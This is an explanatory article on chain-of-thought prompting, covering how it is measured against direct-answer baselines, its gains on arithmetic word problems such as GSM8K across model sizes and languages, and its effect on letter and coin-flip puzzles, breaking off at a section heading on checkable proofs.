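# Chain-of-thought prompting across tasks: arithmetic, logic, translation, summarisation, sentiment and images

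## What chain-of-thought prompting is and how its uses are sorted

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way of getting a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and tested it on arithmetic problems, commonsense questions and small puzzles with letters and coins. Other researchers have since applied it to translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and questions about images. Writing the steps takes time and computing power, so it is useful to know for which tasks they improve the answer.

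A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. It produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The *prompt* is the text the user supplies for the model to continue. Rewording the prompt changes nothing inside the model, but it can produce a very different reply. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Chain-of-thought prompting relies on this, because once the model has written a reasoning step, it predicts the answer from both the question and that step.

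Prompts are either *few-shot*, with a few worked examples of the task, or *zero-shot*, with an instruction or a fixed phrase but no examples.

### One question put three ways

Wei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The correct answer is 9.

A prompt for a *direct answer*, meaning one with no written steps, puts a solved example before the question. In the example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution states only that the answer is 11. The cafeteria question follows in the same layout. The model copies the pattern and gives only a number, which in this illustration is 27.

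Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting keeps both questions the same and changes only the example's solution. The solution now shows that Roger starts with 5 balls and gets 6 more from 2 cans of 3, and 5 + 6 = 11, so the answer is 11. The model again imitates the example, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remain after lunch and 3 + 6 = 9, so the answer is 9. The written steps before the answer are called the *rationale*. A real prompt contains several such examples. Wei and colleagues wrote eight by hand and used the same eight for four of their five arithmetic tests.

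By definition, a chain of thought comes before the answer. Wei and colleagues preferred the term to "explanation" partly because explanations typically come after the answer, when they can no longer affect it.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt. They put the question after the letter Q and began the answer, after the letter A, with "Let's think step by step." For the cafeteria question, the model would continue with its own reasoning about the apples. A second prompt repeats all of this text, including the rationale, and adds a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number. A short program then extracts the first piece of text in the right format, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. The few-shot format needs no second prompt because its examples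 already end in the format the tester wants. However, someone has to write examples for each kind of task, whereas Kojima and colleagues used the same sentence for every task.

The survey *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2023) divides a good rationale into two parts. "Bridging objects" are the items the model has to pass through to reach the answer, and "language templates" are the words that connect those items and supply the knowledge needed. In the tennis-ball example, the numbers and the sum are bridging objects, and the phrases about Roger and his cans are the template.

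Qiao, Ou and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting*, put the difference between the formats into notation. Let T be the prompt, Q the question and A the answer. A direct answer comes from the probability p(A | T, Q), the chance of that answer given the prompt and the question. With a chain of steps C in between, the same probability becomes

p(A | T, Q) = Σ p(A | T, Q, C) × p(C | T, Q),

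where the sum runs over all possible chains. In practice the model usually writes a single chain and then answers on the strength of it. A sound chain can make the right answer much more likely, and a slip early in the chain can carry through to the end.

### The gain, and two ways to get a direct answer

The *gain* from chain-of-thought is the score with chain-of-thought minus the score with direct answers, in points. A model that solves 70 of 100 problems with written steps and 55 without them has a gain of 15 points. If the steps lower the score, the gain is negative.

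The score to subtract is hard to obtain because many recent models write out their working even when told not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model told to write only the final answer to a problem about dividing 10 by a fraction. The model began with the rule about multiplying by the reciprocal and continued for 84 tokens. A score from such replies already includes part of the effect that the tester is trying to measure.

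Ariel and colleagues therefore distinguish two baselines. For a *requested baseline*, the tester asks for the answer alone, and the model may ignore the request. For a *forced baseline*, the tester starts the answer in the model's reply and cuts the model off after a few words. In their version, the tester writes the start of a box for the final answer, and the model may add at most 16 tokens, enough for a number but not for much working. The chain-of-thought condition has the same box and adds the sentence from Kojima and colleagues.

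The requested baseline is closer to what a team will see if it deploys a model with an instruction to be brief. The forced baseline keeps written steps out, but starting a reply and cutting it short can disturb some models. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither isolates the effect of reasoning alone, and the choice between them can change which of two models seems to gain more from chain-of-thought prompting.

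The early papers did not draw this distinction. Wei and colleagues showed the model examples containing only answers, which Ariel and colleagues class as a requested baseline because nothing forced the model to follow the pattern. Kojima and colleagues came closer to a forced baseline by starting the reply with a cue such as "The answer is".

### Prompted steps and built-in reasoning

In the examples so far, the steps come from the prompt. Developers now also train models to write steps by themselves before answering. This is *built-in reasoning*, and a model trained this way is a *reasoning model*. OpenAI, for instance, trained its o-series to "think longer and harder", according to its *Reasoning best practices*.

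Users can often control built-in reasoning. OpenAI's effort setting runs from "none" to "max", although each model accepts only some of the values. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, turns reasoning on by default in Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Users can turn it off in Sonnet 5, but in Opus 5 only at the effort level "high" or below. They cannot turn it off in Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS. In those models, users can only adjust the effort, and the model determines for each request whether to write reasoning steps and how many.

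Prompted steps and built-in reasoning need separate accounts. A prompting test holds the model fixed and varies only the prompt, so any difference in score comes from the prompt. A comparison between a reasoning model and an older model varies the training as well. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a reasoning model's prompt measures only what the extra request adds to the steps the model already takes, so a gain near zero would be little evidence about whether the task benefits from steps.

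A model may still be doing chain-of-thought when its built-in reasoning is switched off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, compared six conditions: built-in reasoning on, off, off with "Think step by step" in the prompt, off with a mild request for the answer alone, off with a strict request for the answer alone, and off with the start of the answer already in place. Neither the switch nor the requests reliably stopped a model from reasoning in its visible reply, so a careful test has to look at what the model wrote.

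### How researchers sort the uses

Wei and colleagues sorted their tests into three families. The arithmetic tests are word problems like the one about the apples. The commonsense tests require general background knowledge, such as whether a pear would sink in water. The symbolic tests are artificial puzzles, such as joining the last letters of "Lady Gaga" to get "ya", or working out whether a coin is still heads up after one person flips it and another does not.

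The borders between families are partly a matter of judgement. One of the commonsense tests, Date Understanding, involves working out a date from a short description. Kojima and colleagues moved it to a fourth family, "other logical reasoning", because it relies less on prior knowledge than on reasoning about how dates relate.

Surveys have also sorted these uses in other ways. Yu and colleagues group tasks by where the necessary information is found. In "closed-domain" tasks the question contains all of it, in "open-domain" tasks the model must supply some from its own knowledge, and code generation is a separate class. *Navigate through Enigmatic Labyrinth A Survey of Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) keeps the three original families and adds logical and multimodal reasoning, which includes reasoning about pictures and sounds. By 2026 prompting was only one topic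 among several. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) lists nine "paradigms". Some are kinds of task, such as mathematical or visual and temporal reasoning, and others are techniques, such as looking up documents or using tools.

The surveys by Yu, Chu and Anand have no separate class for translation, summarisation or sentiment analysis. They start from reasoning, and few people would call translation a reasoning task. Researchers who tried chain-of-thought prompting on these tasks simply reused the same method. For example, *Towards Making the Most of ChatGPT for Machine Translation* (2023) uses a zero-shot prompt with instructions to translate a sentence "step by step" and then provide the complete sentence.

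A scheme with room for most of these tasks comes from Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They collected comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct answers from papers at three 2024 conferences and assigned each task to one of 14 categories. They went by the description of the task and took no account of how well models did on it, which keeps the categories from building in the conclusion. The categories are:

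- Symbolic and algorithmic: puzzles that a program could solve, such as coin flips or sorting words
- Math: grade-school sums up to advanced mathematics, with physics questions
- Logical reasoning: deduction, induction, analogy and logic puzzles
- Commonsense reasoning: knowledge that most people have
- Encyclopedic knowledge: expert knowledge of a subject
- Spatial and temporal reasoning: navigation, or the order of events
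- Multi-hop QA: questions that need several facts in a row
- Context-aware QA: questions about a given passage, table or knowledge graph
- Entailment: whether one text follows from another, including fact-checking
- Text classification: a small set of labels for topic, sentiment or hate speech
- Generation: writing text, including translation, dialogue and code
- Meta-linguistic: questions about language itself, such as the main subject of a sentence
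- Mixed datasets: collections with many kinds of task
- Other: whatever fits nowhere else, such as a model's stated confidence

Translation thus falls under generation and sentiment analysis under text classification. Summarisation is also text generation, though the descriptions do not mention it. The scheme has no category for questions about images because Sprague and colleagues left out models that take images as input. They also left out models that developers had fine-tuned for chain-of-thought.

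Sprague and colleagues also distinguish symbolic tasks from non-symbolic ones, a division that cuts across the 14 categories and that they treat as more basic. A *symbolic task* maps naturally onto an agreed formal system, such as algebra or first-order logic. Multiplying 12 by 4 is symbolic, since anyone can write it as an expression and enter it into a calculator. Deciding where on a river to hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is not, because there is no agreed formalism for rivers and cups. Some tasks lie in between, such as murder mysteries in which the culprit is whoever had motive, means and opportunity, but the reader needs common sense to tell who had a motive. This sense of "symbolic" includes arithmetic, so it is broader than the family of that name in Wei and colleagues, which contains only the letter and coin puzzles.

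### What the tests measure

For a sum or a multiple-choice question, a program can check the model's answer against the correct one, and the score is the share of answers that are right. A sentence has many good translations and an article has many good summaries, so researchers often score these tasks with a *reference-based metric*, which automatically measures how closely a generated text matches one written by a person. A ten-point gain on such a metric is not equivalent to a ten-point gain in accuracy, even when both scales run from 0 to 100.

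Another problem with long written answers is that the steps and the answer can run together. When Sprague and colleagues tested free-form responses, they had the model plan its response first, then gave the response without the plan to a second model for grading.

Sentiment analysis also differs from translation in its output, which is a label from a fixed set rather than a new text. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting, gives the examples of labelling "I love this movie." and translating the Finnish "Hyvää huomenta." as "Good morning". The main uses of chain-of-thought prompting compare as follows.

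| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Usual scoring | Ability under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | A short story with numbers and a question | A number | Share of answers right | Finding the right calculations and carrying them out in order |
| Symbol manipulation and formal logic | Letters, coin flips or a set of premises | A string, or a verdict such as true, false or unknown | Share of answers right | Applying explicit rules over several steps without losing track |
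| Commonsense, factual knowledge and multi-step reading | A question, sometimes with passages of text | An option, a yes or no, or a short phrase | Share of answers right | Recalling background knowledge and combining facts |
| Translation | A text in one language | The text in another language | Reference-based metric or human ratings | Carrying meaning across languages in natural wording |
| Summarisation | A long text | A short text | Reference-based metric, or ratings by people or models | Picking out what matters and leaving out the rest |
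| Sentiment analysis | A review, post or comment | A label such as positive or negative | Agreement with human labels | Recognising an attitude, including one that the writer only implies |
| Questions about images and diagrams | A picture and a question in words | An option or a short answer | Share of answers right | Reading visual detail and relating it to the question |
| Pattern learning | Examples that follow an unstated rule, and a new case | A verdict on whether the new case fits | Share of answers right | Picking up a regularity that is hard to put into words |
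| Face recognition | A face and several candidates | The matching candidate | Share of answers right | Telling faces apart by sight |
| Character-level tasks | A word and a question about its letters | A count, a letter or an altered word | Share of answers right | Access to spelling, which a model that reads in tokens does not see directly |

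## Arithmetic word problems

Researchers first tried chain-of-thought prompting on arithmetic word problems, where the gains are among the largest on any kind of task. Most of the evidence comes from GSM8K ("Grade School Math 8K"), a set of about 8,500 problems by human writers that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Researchers use 1,319 of the problems for testing and the rest for training.

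Each problem takes between two and eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. They had people write each problem instead of filling in templates, so that the problems would differ in more than names and numbers. Every problem comes with a solution in ordinary sentences and a final number, and only the number counts towards the score.

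### One problem worked through

Sprague and colleagues illustrate the test with a problem about a head count. Courtney says that 48 people were there, and Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%. How many people were there if Kelly is right?

Courtney's number, 48, is 20% more than the true number. If x is the true number, then x + 0.2x = 48, so 1.2x = 48 and x = 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40. A tempting mistake is to take 20% off 48 in a single step, which applies the 20% to Courtney's number instead of the true number and gives 48 × 0.8 = 38.4, which is not a whole number of people.

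Sprague and colleagues split solving a word problem into two stages. *Planning* means identifying the quantities in the story and how they relate, which here gives 1.2x = 48. *Execution* means doing the calculation and keeping track of intermediate results. Planning is the hard part of the head-count problem, since the only calculation is a division.

Other problems require more execution. In one, Mrs Lim got 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 in the evening and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold some at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. The plan is easy to see, but the solver has to find this morning's 50 gallons, the total of 200 and the 176 sold before reaching the answer of $616. A mistake at any step earns no marks, so a wrong final number does not show whether planning or execution failed.

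### The first gains, by size of model

Before chain-of-thought prompting, Cobbe and colleagues trained models to write out their steps. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 family by training them further on GSM8K's practice problems. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a full solution first, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Their best system, in which a second model chose among 100 attempted solutions, reached 55%.

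Wei and colleagues matched that score without training on the problems, using only the eight worked examples in their prompt. They ran the same comparison on models of very different sizes, with these GSM8K scores in percent:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | With written steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
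| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the GSM8K score of every model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. These models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues concluded that the benefit appears only in large models, at around 100 billion parameters.

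That threshold, seen in models from 2022, no longer held for the 2024 models that Sprague and colleagues tested. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 18.5% to 85.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 20.7% to 87.9% for Qwen 2 7B, the latter being the largest gain among their 14 models. Sprague and colleagues note that developers now train models heavily on step-by-step reasoning. A small model therefore no longer has to learn it from a few examples in the prompt.

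The gain also depended on the number of steps a problem needs. On the single-operation subset of MAWPS, another arithmetic test, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% both with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and GPT-3 175B fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with it. On the multi-step subset, MultiArith, PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3 from 33.8% to 91.7%. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because a model that already solves 94% of the problems has little room to improve.

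Wei and colleagues read rationales that LaMDA 137B wrote for GSM8K problems. Of 50 that led to a correct answer, nearly all were sound. Of 50 that led to a wrong answer, 46% were almost right, with a calculation error or a missing step, and 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. They also passed the equations in the rationales to a calculator, which raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 56.9% to 58.6%. So once these models wrote out their steps, most of the remaining errors were in planning, such as misreading the problem.

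The larger PaLM avoided many such errors. One problem is to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion-parameter model first converted 4 feet to 48 inches and answered 8.

### What the steps have to contain

Chain-of-thought prompting changes several things at once. The model writes more text, it writes an equation, and it may recall useful knowledge along the way. To find out which of these matters, Wei and colleagues tested three cut-down versions of the prompt:

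- *Equation only*: the model writes an equation and then the answer, without any words of explanation.
- *Dots*: the model writes a row of dots as long as the equation would be. This gives it extra tokens, and therefore extra computation, with no content.
- *Steps after the answer*: the model gives the answer first and the reasoning second. If the steps helped only by calling up relevant knowledge, this version should help too.

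The scores for LaMDA 137B, in percent, were:

| Prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Full written steps | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Dots | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Steps after the answer | 6.1 | 43.6 |

Prompting the model to output dots in place of reasoning, or to give its reasoning after the answer, did no better than prompting for the answer directly. Prompting for only an equation before the answer helped on MAWPS, where many problems need one or two operations, but not on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues explain that longer word problems are hard to turn into an equation in one step.

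One example is a ping-pong problem. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20, so he scores 4 + 5 = 9 in total. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. It made a planning error by taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and an execution error, because 4 + 20 × 0.25 is 9. The faulty equation would have given the right answer by luck if the model had calculated it correctly.

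The exact style of the steps mattered less. When two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, against 14.3% with the original steps. With deliberately terse steps it scored 11.1%, still well above its score when answering directly.

### Steps without examples

Kojima and colleagues showed that chain-of-thought prompting can work without solved examples. With the version of GPT-3 known as text-davinci-002, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7% and the MultiArith score from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, eight solved examples without steps gave 15.6%, and eight with steps gave 48.7%. As in the few-shot experiments, the method helped little on easy problems. The score rose from 74.6% to 78.0% on the one-equation problems of SingleEq and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on the addition and subtraction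 problems of AddSub.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" scored highest, at 78.7%, and the shorter "Let's think" reached 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as the 17.7% with no phrase. The phrases that worked were those that led the model to start writing out its reasoning.

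Worked examples from a different kind of task can be worse than none. Kojima and colleagues gave the model examples from a multiple-choice test of commonsense knowledge and then tested it on MultiArith. It scored 27.0%, against 88.2% with arithmetic examples and 78.7% with no examples and only the sentence "Let's think step by step".

The two formats also led to different mistakes. With the sentence alone, the model sometimes reached the right answer, carried on reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. With worked examples, it tended to fail when a step combined three numbers, as in (3 + 2) × 4.

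### Planning and execution, tested separately

The early experiments show that steps help, but they leave open whether the steps improve planning, execution or both. Sprague and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They used four models from 2024 and compared five ways of answering the same question, all with worked examples in the prompt:

1. *Direct answer*. The model gives only the answer.
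2. *Written steps*. The model uses ordinary chain-of-thought.
3. *Plan, then direct answer*. The model first writes a formal plan. For arithmetic, the plan is a short program in the Python programming language. It then gives the answer immediately, without working through the program.
4. *Plan, then written steps*. The model writes the same kind of plan and then works through it line by line in words and numbers.
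5. *Plan, then tool*. The model writes the plan, and a computer runs it.

For the head-count problem, the program might store 48 as the reported number and 0.2 as the overstatement, then calculate 48 / (1 + 0.2). The three versions that start with a plan differ only in what does the division and how.

In *program-aided prompting*, the model writes a program and a computer runs it. The model no longer executes the steps itself, so every remaining error comes from the plan or from code that does not run. Running the program does not correct a bad plan, so Python will return 38.4 for 48 × 0.8 even if the problem calls for a different calculation.

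Sprague and colleagues used two arithmetic tests, GSM8K and GSM8K-Hard, the second of which has the same problems with larger numbers. They also used two logic tests, FOLIO and ContextHub, which require the model to apply logical rules to statements in English. For the logic tests, the plan is a set of logical formulas instead of a Python program, and the tool is an automatic theorem prover called Z3. ContextHub includes deductive questions, which go from given facts to a conclusion, and abductive ones, which go from an outcome back to its explanation.

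The scores for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, in percent, were:

| Test | Direct answer | Plan, then direct answer | Plan, then written steps | Written steps | Plan, then tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.1 | 42.2 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 12.8 | 15.8 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 68.0 |
| ContextHub, deductive | 50.0 | 53.5 | 65.5 | 67.5 | 91.7 |
| ContextHub, abductive | 58.9 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 62.2 | 73.9 |
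| FOLIO | 69.5 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

Writing a plan raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 3 percentage points over answering directly, and working through the plan in writing raised it by another 52. Running the plans in Python gave the correct answer 94.4% of the time, so the model could set up the problems but usually could not calculate the results without writing out the intermediate values. GPT-4o mini followed the same pattern, scoring 32.8% when answering directly, 39.3% with a plan, and 92.0% with a plan and written steps.

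Sprague and colleagues conclude that written steps mainly help with execution, and call them "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a calculator or a theorem prover. Results on GSM8K-Hard support this description. Written steps scored much higher than direct answers, but Python scored 18 to 26 points higher than written steps in all four models.

Results on GSM8K do not justify the word "poor". The numbers in its problems are small enough for a model to handle in writing, and three of the four models scored higher with plain written steps than with Python. The exception was Mistral 7B, the weakest, which scored 59.8% with Python and 56.2% with written steps.

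On the logic tests, the theorem prover was far ahead on the deductive part of ContextHub, but on FOLIO it was no better than written steps, and in three of the four models it was worse than a direct answer. Between 17% and 47% of the formulas that the models wrote for FOLIO would not run, and Sprague and colleagues replaced each failure with a random guess. The prover's usefulness depends on how well the model can write in the prover's language.

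### Can a model plan without writing?

In the experiment by Sprague and colleagues, every plan was written out. A Python program with a line for each quantity is close to a chain of thought, so the results do not show whether models can plan without writing out steps. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* by asking for different parts of the solution separately.

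One problem is about Weng, who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The full task is to find the answer, 10. A second version drops the story and asks for the value of 12 × (50/60), which requires only execution. A third keeps the story but asks for the expression 12 × (50/60) without its value, which requires only planning. The last replaces the numbers with letters, so the answer is x × (y/60).

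Cheng and colleagues then measured how much written steps raised scores on each version, averaged over four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The gain was 62.8 points on the full task and 58.7 on the bare calculation, but only 17.6 when the model had to produce the expression with numbers and 6.7 with letters. Written steps therefore helped execution much more than planning. Planning was still far from perfect, as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 45.7% on the version with letters and the largest model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, scored 76.8%.

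They also looked inside Llama 3, which processes text through a stack of layers, while it answered simple one- or two-step problems without writing anything first. The choice of operation, such as plus or minus, emerged around layers 13 and 14, and the calculation began at about layer 18. To check that the earlier layers set the operation, they took the model's internal state for "x − y" and inserted it while the model was processing a problem about 5 + 3. The answer changed from 8 to 2.

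These results fit the 2024 models better than those of 2022. LaMDA failed on GSM8K when it had to write the equation in one go, and more than half of its faulty rationales showed a serious misunderstanding. For such a model, the words in the steps probably also helped with planning. Later models can usually set up a grade-school problem at once, so they need the steps only for the calculation.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) infer in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* that steps help mainly by steering the model towards a coherent structure, and that the logical correctness of each step matters less. They counted how often a model's GSM8K solutions followed a fixed pattern of quantities, an operation, a result and a closing answer, both for prompts with arithmetic examples and for prompts borrowed from other tasks, such as questions about sport. The more closely the solutions followed the pattern,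 the higher the score, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 across the models.

The correlation is strong, but it does not rule out the execution account, because a model that writes out quantities, an operation and a result has also written out its calculation. Prompts about sport would both lower the structure score and remove the written arithmetic.

### Other languages

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in ten other languages. Its main finding was that large models, unlike smaller ones, could solve multi-step problems even in languages that made up less than 0.01% of their training text. *mCoT* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B, with worked examples in the prompt, scored 45.6% in English, 32.4% in French, 7.2% in Swahili and 2.8% in Telugu.

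Recent studies mostly compare reasoning steps written in the language of the question with steps written in English. They show how well written steps work in each language, but not how many points they add over a direct answer. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) reports the comparison with English for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,240 questions per language. Both models did significantly worse when they reasoned in Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo or Amharic than in English. The difference was not significant for Twi, probably because both models did so badly on the Twi questions that the language of the steps hardly mattered.

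The penalty for writing reasoning steps in the question's language instead of English shrinks in stronger models. In *DeepSEA* (2026), English steps always did at least as well, but on MGSM the results were often close. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the results were nearly identical, including in languages with little training text.

Models with built-in reasoning often choose for themselves which language to reason in. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, wrote more than 90% of its reasoning in English for most of the languages tested. A high score on problems translated into Thai may therefore show that a model can read a question in Thai and reason about it in English, but it is weaker evidence that the model can reason in Thai.

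Some of the gap between languages also comes from translation errors and ambiguities in the original test. According to *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), a corrected edition called MGSM-Rev2 changed 15.8% of the questions on average to fix these problems.

### Changed numbers and changed wording

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its problems and solutions may be in the training data of later models. A model that had memorised an answer could give it without any steps. Sprague and colleagues point out that memorisation would therefore raise the score for direct answers and make the gain from chain-of-thought prompting look smaller.

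GSM8K-Hard gives one check on whether the gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends on memorised answers, because it replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with harder ones. Chain-of-thought prompting still raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.0% to 60.3%, a gain of 34.3 points, compared with 37.0 on GSM8K. The gain fell from 33.9 points to 18.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 66.9 to 28.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

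Harder arithmetic does not fully explain the lower scores, because Llama 3.1 70B still fell from 94.4% on GSM8K to 68.0% on GSM8K-Hard when Python did the calculations. Either the unusual numbers made it harder for the model to plan a solution, or some of the stories stopped making sense with them. For example, a problem can easily break when a head count is in the millions and must still come out as a whole number.

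GSM-Symbolic makes gentler changes. *LPDS* (2026) describes it as turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers vary while the solution method stays the same. A template for the head-count problem might produce 66 people and an overstatement of 10%, giving the answer 60. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) notes that models often do worse on these versions than on the originals, and takes this as a sign of some memorisation. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), three small models scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 70.7% even after fine-tuning on written solutions.

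Such drops may have causes other than memorisation. Cheng and colleagues argue that they can come from calculation errors, since new numbers may be harder to work with. Strict formatting rules in the prompt may also lower some models' scores, so *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reran 20 of the open-weight models from the original GSM-Symbolic study with both the original prompt and reworded ones. A model can solve a problem but lose the mark if it phrases its last line differently and the scoring program picks up the wrong number.

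### What GSM8K can still test

By 2024, the best models were scoring close to the maximum on GSM8K. When they wrote out their steps, GPT-4o scored 95.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.1%. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them, so a perfect model might score about 98%. With 1,319 test problems, a score of 96% has a sampling margin of about one point either way, so the test can no longer rank the strongest models.

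Some of the faults are easy to find. One of the three problems that Cobbe and colleagues print as examples has a wrong answer. Tina buys 36 cans of soda for six people. Three of them drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 and gets 11. The scoring program would mark a model wrong for answering a problem like this correctly.

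The gain from written steps has also shrunk for the strongest models. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from 2026, on 100 GSM8K questions with its built-in reasoning switched off. "Let's think step by step" added 1.4 points to its requested baseline and 6.1 points to its forced baseline, in which it had room for only a few words. In 2024, GPT-4o gained 37 points in a test by Sprague and colleagues, who checked that its direct answers came almost at once. Qwen4-Max apparently doesn't need to write down most of the calculations that GPT-4o had to, although memorised answers would produce the same result.

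Direct-answer scores on GSM8K are now more informative than scores with written steps. Making a model answer without writing still shows how much arithmetic it can do that way, and repeating the test with freshly generated numbers shows how much of that is memory. Scores with written steps remain useful for small models, which still have room to improve, and for detecting when a change has harmed a strong model. If a strong model's score falls from 96% to 85% after a new prompt or a round of training, something has gone wrong with a basic skill.

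## Symbol manipulation and formal logic

A word problem tests reading and calculation together. To test step-by-step work on its own, Wei and colleagues devised two puzzles that people find easy but earlier language models mostly failed. Other researchers used formal logic, where a program can check each written step as well as the answer.

### Last letters and coin flips

In *last-letter concatenation*, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Ada Lovelace" gives "ae". In *coin flip*, it has to determine whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others do not.

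Neither the letter puzzle nor the coin puzzle requires knowledge of the world. For the letter puzzle, Wei and colleagues combined common first names and surnames at random, so few of the answers can have appeared in training text. The model does need to keep track of the letters so far or which side of the coin is facing up, which researchers call *state tracking*. Guessing gets half the coin flips right but almost none of the letter strings.

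With direct answers, LaMDA 137B scored 5.8% on two-word names and 49.0% on coin flip. With worked examples that spelled out the steps, it scored 77.5% and 99.6%. Wei and colleagues repeated two control experiments from arithmetic. Replacing the steps with a row of dots gave 7.2% and 50.7%, and putting the steps after the answer gave 0.0% and 50.2%. As in arithmetic, the steps had to have content and come before the answer.

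The worked examples show the whole method, so the model only has to repeat it with new letters. Small models still did poorly, and PaLM's accuracy on two-word names rose from roughly 18% with 8 billion parameters to 85% with 62 billion and 99% with 540 billion. The wording of the examples also mattered more than it had in arithmetic. LaMDA scored 99.6% on coin flip with the original examples, but 77.5% and 71.4% when two other members of the team wrote the steps.

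Kojima and colleagues tested the zero-shot version on four-word names and four possible coin flips. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 0.2% to 57.6% on last letters and from 12.8% to 91.4% on coin flip. Guessing would score 50% on coin flip, so without the added phrase the model was probably often failing to reply with a usable yes or no. When Kojima and colleagues changed the cue for the answer to "The answer is", the direct score rose to 53.8% and the step-by-step score was 87.8%, which reduced the gain from 78.6 points to 34.0.

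Some of the remaining errors occur simply because the model loses track of the current state. In one rationale from *Code Prompting* (2023), the model wrote that the coin stayed heads up because Valencia did not flip it, and then that it "remains tails up" because Walter did not flip it either.

### Inputs longer than the examples

Wei and colleagues also tested whether a model could apply the method to inputs longer than those in the worked examples. The examples had two words or two possible flips, and the test questions had three or four. Models that answered directly failed on the longer inputs of both puzzles. With written steps, PaLM 540B got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right, while PaLM 62B got 59.6% and 13.4%.

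The scores support a weaker claim than Wei and colleagues' conclusion that chain-of-thought prompting helps large models generalise to longer inputs. PaLM 540B scored 94.8% on three words. If it had made errors at the same rate per word, it would have scored about 93% on four, but it scored 30 points lower. Moving further from the two-word examples therefore seems to have reduced its accuracy, beyond the effect of having more words to process.

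### Proofs that a program can check

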